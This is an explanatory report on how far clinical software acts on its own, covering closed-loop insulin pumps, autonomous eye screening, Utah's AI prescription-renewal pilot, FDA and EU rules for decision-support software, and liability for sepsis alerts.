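People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin lets acids build up in the blood over several hours, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis. Too much can lower glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures and occasionally death. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and sleep. Patients traditionally made many dosing decisions a day, but none while they were asleep.

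A closed-loop system takes over much of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. Control-IQ, the algorithm in pumps from the US company Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and applies fixed rules:

- If it predicts less than 70 mg/dL, it stops the insulin.
- If it predicts more than 160 mg/dL, it increases the background flow.
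- If it predicts more than 180 mg/dL, it can give an extra dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount.

A wrong prediction therefore usually causes a small error, which the algorithm can start to correct at the next reading. A clinician chooses the initial settings, and the patient still has to enter meals. If the pump loses the sensor signal for about 20 minutes, it returns to its preset rate. The patient or a parent takes over, not a clinician.

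Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested Control-IQ, a closed-loop system that doses insulin automatically, in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They assigned 112 people aged 14 or older to the closed loop and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. The closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent slightly less time with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL).

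Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning a glucose level so low that the patient needs help. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis after the tubing set that delivers insulin failed. The trial was too small to measure rare harms. With no severe episodes among 112 people followed for six months, the true rate could still be about five per 100 people a year.

The best-known recalls concern the equipment around the algorithm. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Medtronic had earlier recalled pumps, including a closed-loop model, because a broken ring could leave the insulin cartridge loose. The FDA's notice listed 2,175 injuries and one death.

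A faulty sensor is a particular danger for a closed loop. A patient who feels well despite a falsely low reading of 55 mg/dL might check it with a finger-prick test, but an algorithm that relies on the sensor would withhold insulin. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors, a type that some automated pumps rely on, gave falsely low readings. It reported 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected to the fault. These totals include people who dosed themselves as well as any who used a closed loop, so they are not evidence that either method is safer.

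### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often without symptoms until the patient starts to lose sight. Regular screening finds the damage while doctors can still treat it, but many patients miss their appointments with an eye specialist. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary-care clinic do the screening. Staff photograph both eyes, and machine-learning software refers the patient to a specialist if it detects more than mild disease. Otherwise, it advises another test in 12 months.

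The FDA authorised the software in 2018 for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. It doesn't screen for other eye diseases or choose a treatment. If the photographs are too poor to read, staff retake them, and if that fails they send the patient to a specialist.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* reports the trial that led to authorisation. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues recruited 900 people at ten primary-care sites and compared the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images for 819 of them. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the preset minimums of 85% and 82.5%. The manufacturer, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial.

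Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. At those rates the software finds 87 of them, misses 13 and refers about 84 people unnecessarily. A false referral leads to a visit to a specialist, who examines the patient before treating anything. A missed case is worse, because the patient leaves with a reassuring result and may not return for a year. If the patient does come back, the disease has usually progressed slowly enough for the next test to catch it in time.

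Performance can be much worse on routine photographs. In a study published in 2021, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues ran seven machine-learning screening programs on stored images from 23,724 US veterans, so no patient's care depended on the results. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. The researchers didn't name the programs, so a clinic couldn't use the results to choose one.

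Poor photographs can also lead to unnecessary referrals. In 2020 Beede, Baylor and colleagues described clinics in Thailand where nurses used a Google eye-screening program, also based on machine learning. The program rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because the rooms were too bright. Some patients then had to travel a long way to see a specialist, though their eyes might have been healthy.

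Autonomous screening has the clearest advantage when the alternative is no examination. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to an immediate autonomous eye test or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the autonomous group had been screened, compared with 22% of the referral group. The trial measured completed examinations and follow-up visits, so it doesn't show how much vision loss the software prevented.

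### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's system uses generative AI to interview patients who want to renew a prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system operates under a state programme that temporarily relaxes certain rules for companies testing AI. According to the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), 192 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

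The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed, describes how the software renews a prescription. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and checks Surescripts, a US network that holds pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. The software can renew the existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

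The software must pass a case to a physician if the request falls outside guidelines, the case is complicated, the information conflicts or the patient's answers suggest that the drug is causing harm. For example, a newer prescription with a different dose triggers this rule. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The rule depends on the software recognising a problem, so it gives little protection when the problem appears in neither the patient's answers nor the pharmacy record.

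The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients or renewals | When a physician reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, in every case |
| Three | All later renewals | Afterwards, in a monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

In phase one, the software only drafts a renewal for a physician to approve. From phase two, it acts autonomously, and a patient may have taken the tablets before anyone reviews the decision.

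Published accounts differ on the details. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives a December start and a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, not 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes review of a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires review of every case.

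The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure before physicians reduce their oversight, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients in phase one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

Checking a sample of renewals afterwards is a weak way to find rare errors. If the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are dangerous, a 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Complaints and pharmacists' questions might reveal errors that the sample misses, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may not connect this with a renewed prescription.

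#### Where 91% and 97% come from

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes the state's data sheet, reports that the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

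A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare explains that at least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommendations. The 97% therefore also counts cases in which the physicians disagreed and one sided with the software, so it is not a separate measurement of accuracy.

| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Cases per 100 requests |
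|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | About 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information; second approved | About 4 |
| Renew | Neither approved | About 2 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed with the caution | About 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician thought it overcautious | About 9 |

For a hospital or regulator judging the software, 91% is the more useful figure, because a second opinion on just the rejected cases can only raise the approval rate. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved cases, they might have disagreed with some of the approvals, and the share approved by both physicians could not have exceeded 91%.

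Neither figure measures how safe the software would be without supervision. The physicians reviewed information the software had collected, so if it failed to ask about a recent fall, they might not know to ask either. They could also see its recommendation, which creates a risk of automation bias. They worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Even a renewal that all the physicians agree on can later harm the patient.

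The sample was also small. If the results covered 250 requests, about 180 would have led to recommendations to renew, and chance alone could move the 91% by about four percentage points in either direction. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but agreement can't reveal mistakes that the software and the physicians share.

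Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that, in response to the overcautious cases, the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily. But a more permissive system would also approve some riskier requests, so the May results would no longer apply to it.

Early safety reports from Utah are only partly reassuring. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between physicians and the software as minor-to-moderate risk at most. However, outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office also did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit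 for later phases.

#### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient's dose, side effects or other drugs may have changed. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without reassessment can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

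The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal, that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that patients must see a physician at regular intervals. This answers the concern about what was happening in April, but it does less to answer the board's broader argument, because the pilot is meant to end physician approval of each renewal.

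Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explained that the software lacks some clinical information, because Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed but not recent blood tests, blood pressure or hospital notes. A hospital might have stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active. The software might also renew an antidepressant for a woman whose doctor has since diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can make that drug unsuitable.

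The office reasonably replies that ordinary renewals often involve little checking. A busy colleague may approve a batch of requests, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. But the office concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, without requiring either.

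The memorandum is less convincing on the choice of drugs. It describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring blood tests for patients taking the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The changes are sensible, but they show that the original list included drugs for which an interview and a pharmacy record were not enough.

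The state later set up a working group with the board. By November it had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The most recent account of the supervision, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), repeats the earlier agreement figures and still describes physicians approving every renewal. So there are no published results from renewals the software issued alone.

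### When autonomy has been acceptable

Developers have mostly given software control over narrow tasks with measurable results, where feedback is fast or a single error is unlikely to cause immediate harm. Insulin is dangerous, but software that doses it receives a new glucose reading within minutes. A missed case of eye disease may not be discovered for a year, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the software gives no treatment.

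Prescription renewals fit these conditions less well. The task is narrow, but the software has nothing like a glucose sensor to show whether a renewal was right. The risk also varies greatly by drug. An extra month of allergy tablets that a patient doesn't need is a small problem, but renewing an anticoagulant for a month when it is unsuitable could cause a fatal bleed. Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous, because a patient who runs out of an anticoagulant may have a stroke.

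Utah's newer acne pilot is a better match. Nolla Health's app can prescribe eight topical treatments, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, and later at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Legion and August AI, so the range of tasks may grow before Doctronic's results are complete.

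Sepsis treatment on a hospital ward meets almost none of the conditions:

| Task | What shows whether the decision was right | How soon | Harm from one wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting insulin | Glucose readings | Minutes | Usually small, because the next adjustment can correct it |
| Screening for eye disease | A specialist's examination or the next screening | Weeks to a year | An extra visit, or delayed treatment |
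| Renewing a prescription | Symptoms, blood tests or a later visit | Days to months | From negligible to fatal, depending on the drug |
| Treating possible sepsis | Blood cultures, organ function and the patient's recovery, none of them conclusive | Hours to days | Can be fatal, whether the software treats or fails to treat |

Treating sepsis isn't a narrow task either, because a doctor has to decide whether the patient has an infection, where it is, which antibiotic to use and how much fluid the heart can tolerate. If software gave antibiotics whenever the revised Epic model raised an alert, at the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, three to seven patients without sepsis would get them for every patient with it. Some would have other infections, but the rest would face side effects for no benefit.

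Parts of sepsis care could still suit automation. For example, software could order a repeat lactate test after a high score without also choosing a drug. The test carries little risk, and a doctor would interpret the result.

### Alerting and acting on the same task

The closest comparison of an alert with autonomous action comes from an older insulin pump that followed a fixed rule. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of 247 people who had been having low glucose at night. Both groups had sensors that could sound an alarm. In one group, the pump also stopped insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell to a preset level, unless the patient intervened.

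Episodes of low glucose at night were about 32% less frequent with automatic stopping. Average glucose control over the three months was similar in the two groups. Four severe episodes occurred with alarms alone and none with automatic stopping, too few to rule out chance. Medtronic, which made the pumps, paid for the trial.

Acting probably worked better than alerting because people sleep through alarms. It also helped that the safe response was the same for nearly everyone and that a two-hour pause does limited harm if the sensor is wrong. Hospitals have a similar problem when a sepsis alert goes unanswered at night, but the software has no equally simple action to take. Because the alarms in this trial went to patients, the trial doesn't show how doctors or nurses would have responded.

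In 2018, Bally, Thabit and colleagues tested closed-loop insulin delivery under conditions closer to ordinary hospital care, in a trial of 136 patients with type 2 diabetes on general wards. Patients with a closed loop spent 66% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 42% for patients whose clinicians managed their insulin in the usual way. No one had severe hypoglycaemia. Clinicians in the comparison group did not receive alerts from the same algorithm, so the trial compared automation with usual care, not decision support.

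No published trial of software for prescription renewal, eye screening or sepsis appears to have randomly assigned patients to software that advises a clinician or to the same software acting alone. Utah could run one for renewals, but it would have to be large. If one in 1,000 physician-approved renewals caused serious harm, detecting twice that rate when the software acts alone would take about 23,500 renewals in each group. The first two phases of the Doctronic pilot cover 1,250 patients in total.

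## Where do regulators draw the line between informing and deciding?

In the US, an alert can need a regulator's authorisation even though a clinician makes the final decision. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision support, but only if clinicians can check the software's advice for themselves, so software whose advice they can reject but not check isn't exempt.

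### Four conditions for exemption

The guidance document FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the Act's four conditions. Software must meet all of them to be exempt:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
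3. It supports a health professional, not a patient, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The first two conditions concern the data the software uses. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a series of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern. Under the third condition, the FDA objects to software that gives one specific answer or instruction instead of options. For the fourth, it recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data.

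None of the conditions distinguishes fixed rules from machine learning. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer can argue for a different reading of the Act.

The alert for a patient on warfarin who is prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would usually be exempt. It uses a medication list, not a signal, and it warns a doctor. If it names the two drugs, describes the bleeding risk and cites the drug's approved labelling, the doctor can check the advice. An alert that read only "do not prescribe" could fail the fourth condition. The status of a hard stop is less certain because the FDA's examples don't include one. It would arguably fail the third condition, because the FDA reads that condition as excluding software intended to replace or direct a clinician's judgement.

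Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance by a regulatory consultancy, includes these examples:

| Software | Conditions it fails, in the FDA's view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | None, if the doctor can review its basis | Exempt |
| Warning of low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug | None, if the doctor can review its basis | Exempt |
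| Long-term heart-risk score | Third | A device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| The same score for the next 24 hours | Third and fourth | Regulated device |
| Sepsis or stroke alarm | Third and fourth | Regulated device |
| Deterioration alert from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | All four | Regulated device |
| Insulin-dose calculator for a patient | Third and fourth | Regulated device |

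### Why an alert can be a device

Suppose a doctor gets a sepsis alert from a model with 66 inputs. She can refuse to act on it, but to check it she would have to find out which inputs raised the score and whether each has a harmless explanation, while a patient who may have sepsis waits for antibiotics. The FDA thinks a clinician in this position is unlikely to have time to review the advice independently, and it expects urgency to increase automation bias. It therefore regulates the alert, even though the doctor makes the decision.

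*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. That is thin support, but the later experiments with medical students and radiologists also found that people follow wrong advice from software. The FDA's further claim that urgency makes this worse needs separate evidence.

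The time test also fits some alerts poorly. The SCREEN sepsis alert used three bedside signs that a nurse could check in a minute or two. It would still be a device under the FDA's example, because it detects a life-threatening condition and notifies a clinician. A drug-interaction alert can be exempt even if it reaches a busy doctor ten minutes before the dose is due, because the exemption depends on how the developer intends clinicians to use the software, not on how much time a particular doctor has.

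The two heart-risk scores differ in how much time a doctor has to consider the result. Both use weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to produce a single result, so both fail the third condition. A doctor can take a week to consider a patient's long-term risk and decide whether to start treatment. If the software predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, she may have to act before she can examine the reasons for the prediction.

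It's much less clear where the limit lies between a day and several years. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a score that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, if doctors use it to plan ahead. But it does regulate software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, even though the admission might be many days away. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical".

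### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised version on 6 January 2026. The Act's four conditions stayed the same, but the agency changed how it applies them.

In the 2022 version, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that software failed the condition if it gave a specific output or directive, or if its maker intended it for time-critical decisions. The FDA also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so an early warning score for sepsis could fail for that reason alone.

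Developers objected that the FDA's guidance went beyond what Congress had written. In February 2023, an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the agency to withdraw it. The FDA refused in January 2025, then loosened some of the disputed positions a year later.

#### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA now says it will use "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. This means the software is still legally a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. An example is software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

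This removes the old policy's incentive for developers to add less suitable drugs to a list just to avoid regulation, which would have made the advice worse. But the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, suggests treating the single recommendation as a list of one item. If other reasonable treatments exist, software that shows only one of them would still be a regulated device.

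Enforcement discretion also gives developers less security than an exemption, because the FDA can withdraw it without a change in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, welcome less regulation of low-risk software but warn that risk scores without proper validation can endanger patients. They also question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of safety. The original Epic Sepsis Model shows why validation matters, although it would not qualify for the new policy, because sepsis alerts also fail the fourth condition.

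#### Did the FDA free time-critical tools?

The FDA also deleted time pressure from its list of reasons for failing the third condition and added it to the fourth. Lawyers disagree about the effect. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) concludes that the deletion lets clinicians use software in more ways without it counting as a device, but doesn't mention that time pressure reappears under the fourth condition. National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026), by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, lists the deletion among the changes that loosened the rules. Covington, Hardian Health, and Gonzalez and Newberger think the change makes little or no practical difference.

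The first published version of the guidance added to the confusion, because the FDA had left a reference to time-critical decisions under the third condition, perhaps by mistake. Two days after its release, lawyers at Polsinelli pointed this out in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The FDA removed the reference when it reissued the guidance on 29 January.

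At an online event in March, FDA digital health specialist Danielle Faruq said that time pressure now counts only under the fourth condition, according to the transcript (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). Her colleague Aneesh Deoras confirmed that the 24-hour heart-risk score fails that condition because the clinician doesn't have enough time to consider the basis of the advice.

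The FDA has therefore not freed time-critical tools in general. Software must meet all four conditions, so easing the third doesn't help a tool that still fails the fourth. Moving time pressure out of the third condition may even close a loophole, because enforcement discretion covers software that fails only that condition. If time pressure had stayed in the third condition, the maker of a sepsis alert could have argued that the alert failed only that one and so qualified for discretion. Under the present wording, the alert also fails the fourth and can't qualify.

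Developers have a little room to argue that their software is exempt. Deoras said that an alert can be exempt, that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that a prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail the fourth condition. For example, a doctor on her morning round might read a list of ward patients at risk of deteriorating the next day. If the list explained each score and she had several hours to consider it, the developer could argue that the software met the fourth condition. But if the software used hourly readings, it would probably still fail the first condition.

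### Which alerting tools have authorisation

Some makers of deterioration and sepsis alerts have obtained FDA clearance, usually by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This route doesn't require a trial showing that patients live longer.

Edelson (2024) reports that the FDA had by then cleared only two AI early warning scores, the Rothman Index and eCART. Pulick and colleagues later used eCART to study treatment recommendations. The FDA cleared the current version of eCART in June 2024 for adults on hospital wards. According to Innolitics's (2024) summary of the clearance, the model had an AUROC of 0.913 for predicting death in a prospective test on 205,946 admissions.

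The count of two depends on what counts as an AI early warning score. *FDA greenlights predictive algorithm system for sudden patient deaths*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an earlier clearance for a platform that includes the Visensia Safety Index, an algorithm that uses vital signs to warn of heart attacks or respiratory failure up to six hours ahead.

For sepsis, the most recent clearance went to Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. The FDA received the application for the company's Sepsis Flagging Device in March 2025 and cleared it on 30 April 2026, according to the agency's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Bayesian Health (2026) calls it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance, but the FDA had already authorised other sepsis software, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctors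 already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture.

Under the FDA's definition, this class of software may include alarms, but clinicians shouldn't use its output as the only factor in deciding whether a patient has sepsis. According to a summary by Innolitics (2026), Bayesian Health's device isn't validated for children, maternity patients, patients within 90 minutes of surgery or trauma patients who haven't been stabilised. A hospital that switched it on for everyone would therefore be using it on some patients for whom its accuracy is unknown.

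#### Tools inside hospital record systems

Hospitals also use alerts that have no such authorisation. RWJBarnabas uses one based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which wasn't among the two scores in Edelson's count. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the revised Epic Sepsis Model in 2025. If Bayesian Health's claim to be first is right, that model had no clearance at the time either.

These tools look much like the FDA's examples of regulated devices. The sepsis model detects a life-threatening condition, and the Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas triggers an alert to a rapid response team. This similarity doesn't prove that Epic or the hospitals have broken the law, because the guidance isn't binding and the FDA decides when to enforce the rules. But one hospital can monitor patients with software the FDA has reviewed, while another monitors patients with the same illness using software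 the FDA hasn't reviewed.

Authorisation is also a poor guide to which tools save lives. The best randomised evidence for a sepsis alert still comes from SCREEN, which tested a fixed rule, and the clearance of Bayesian Health's device doesn't remove the weaknesses of the TREWS study. But FDA review can be useful, for example by making a developer state which patients the software is for and submit evidence of its accuracy.

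#### Transparency rules

A separate set of US rules covers predictive tools that companies supply as part of certified electronic health records. Since January 2025, these companies have had to give users information about each tool, including its purpose, training data, and results in tests of accuracy and fairness. The rules apply whether or not the tool is a medical device, so they cover some software that the FDA hasn't reviewed.

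Such information could help a hospital spot a problem like the original Epic Sepsis Model's reliance on billing codes. It can't replace a test on the hospital's own patients, and a nurse who receives an alert is unlikely to read this background information. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements for AI tools as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. If the requirements are removed, hospitals will have to negotiate for the information in their contracts or do without it.

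### The European approach

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Software with a medical purpose for individual patients is generally a device, and its risk class depends largely on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment into these classes:

| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class |
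|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

All three classes require assessment by an independent body before the product goes on sale.

The EU and the US differ most clearly on drug-interaction software. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under an earlier law, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses, even when it has no direct effect on the body. A warfarin alert can therefore be a regulated device in Europe even if the US exempts it because a doctor can check it.

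Under the European approach, regulators don't have to decide how many hours a doctor needs to review a recommendation. The approach also takes into account that clinicians can follow bad advice even when they have time to check it. But it can make developers pay for an outside assessment of simple software whose reasoning is obvious.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

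This duty doesn't require a clinician to approve every output. For example, an eye-screening program could give results without a specialist's review if trained staff monitored its performance and could stop using the program. An override button doesn't satisfy the duty if the person in charge can't tell when to press it.

The AI Act generally doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. A machine-learning sepsis model would have to meet the Act's oversight duty, but a fixed-rule alert like SCREEN's would not, even though both can be medical devices and both can lead a doctor to give unnecessary antibiotics.

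The duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The EU originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

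## Who is answerable when an alert is wrong, ignored or followed?

A regulator decides whether an alert may go on sale, but not who compensates a patient if the alert contributes to an injury. In the US, the patient can sue the clinician, the hospital and the developer, usually for negligence. The patient has to prove that the defendant owed them reasonable care and didn't provide it, and that this failure caused real harm. For a clinician, reasonable care means what a sensible colleague with the same training would have done in the same situation, given what was known at the time, so a decision that turned out badly isn't necessarily negligent.

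Causation is often the hardest part to prove in sepsis cases. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients die when treated late and 15 die when treated promptly. Of the 20 who die after late treatment, 15 would have died anyway, so there is only a 25% chance that the delay caused any particular death. A family normally has to show that the delay more likely than not caused the death, so on these figures alone they would lose, however careless the delay was. They would win only if late treatment more than doubled the risk, which means prompt treatment would have to more than halve deaths. The three favourable trials of deterioration alerts reported only 15% to 36% fewer deaths, although evidence about an individual patient can be stronger than an average. Many US states let families claim for a lost chance of survival instead, but English courts have refused to.

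### One sepsis alert, five outcomes

In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello describes a hypothetical hospital whose software scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes. The software alerts the bedside nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Before the hospital bought it, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler risk calculator.

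The table shows how the law of negligence and defective products applies to five patients at a hospital like this one. Each patient, or his family, must also prove that the failure caused the injury.

| What happened | Against the clinician, the patient must prove | Against the hospital | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert, followed | Careless treatment, such as penicillin despite a recorded allergy | Unsafe care after the alert, such as antibiotics that took hours to arrive | A defect that delayed the alert |
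| Correct alert, overridden | That a reasonable clinician would have examined or treated him | An employee's negligence, too few staff, or a failure to deal with constant false alarms | A design fault that led to the override, such as a message that was easy to miss |
| False alert, followed | That a reasonable clinician would not have given the treatment | A protocol that required treatment on the strength of the alert alone | A defect beyond the expected rate of false alarms, or misleading claims about accuracy |
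| False alert, overridden | That a proper check would have found some other illness | That its rules or staffing prevented a proper check | Usually no claim, because the software's mistake changed nothing |
| No alert | That his symptoms called for action anyway | A fault it should have noticed, or the removal of older checks without a safe replacement | A defect, and not just one of the cases that any such model misses |

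Following a correct alert usually helps a nurse's defence, because the record shows a prompt response. Clinicians face the greatest risk when they override a correct alert. Even then, the override may have been reasonable, since three out of four patients at the 25% threshold don't have sepsis if the software's estimates are accurate. A nurse who visits the patient, finds him eating breakfast with normal blood pressure, records this and checks him again in an hour has a good defence even if he is septic by evening, and a much stronger one than a nurse who closes the alert from another room.

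A clinician can also be answerable for following a false alert. After a sepsis alert, antibiotics can be a reasonable precaution while a doctor waits for test results. But if she gives a large amount of fluid to a breathless man with heart failure without listening to his chest, she can't defend that decision by citing a score that put his risk of sepsis at 25%.

Overriding a false alert usually harms nobody, so nobody has grounds to sue. The exception is when the patient has a different problem, such as internal bleeding, which can cause a fast pulse and low blood pressure and might trigger a false sepsis alert. A clinician who overrode that alert would be right that the patient didn't have sepsis, but could still be negligent if nobody examined the patient.

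A clinician who misses a fever and falling blood pressure can't simply blame the software for not alerting her, because she should have noticed them herself. The patient may have a better claim against the hospital, particularly if it stopped screening patients at the start of each shift because it expected the software to catch every case.

### What courts have decided so far

Few courts have ruled on injuries like these. Mello and Neel Guha analysed 51 cases of physical injury caused by AI or other software, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In their policy brief *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), they warn that patients may struggle even to bring a claim until the law adapts. Mello thinks cases about ordinary software are the best guide to what courts will do, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI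 Tools in Patient Care*.

Two of these cases went differently for the software developers. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, patients' lawyers argued that the confusing interface of drug-management software had misled physicians. According to the American Council on Science and Health, the court held that this was a viable claim against the developer, which allowed the claim to proceed but did not establish that Cerner had been negligent. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* benefited because the court relied on its software licence, which left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans.

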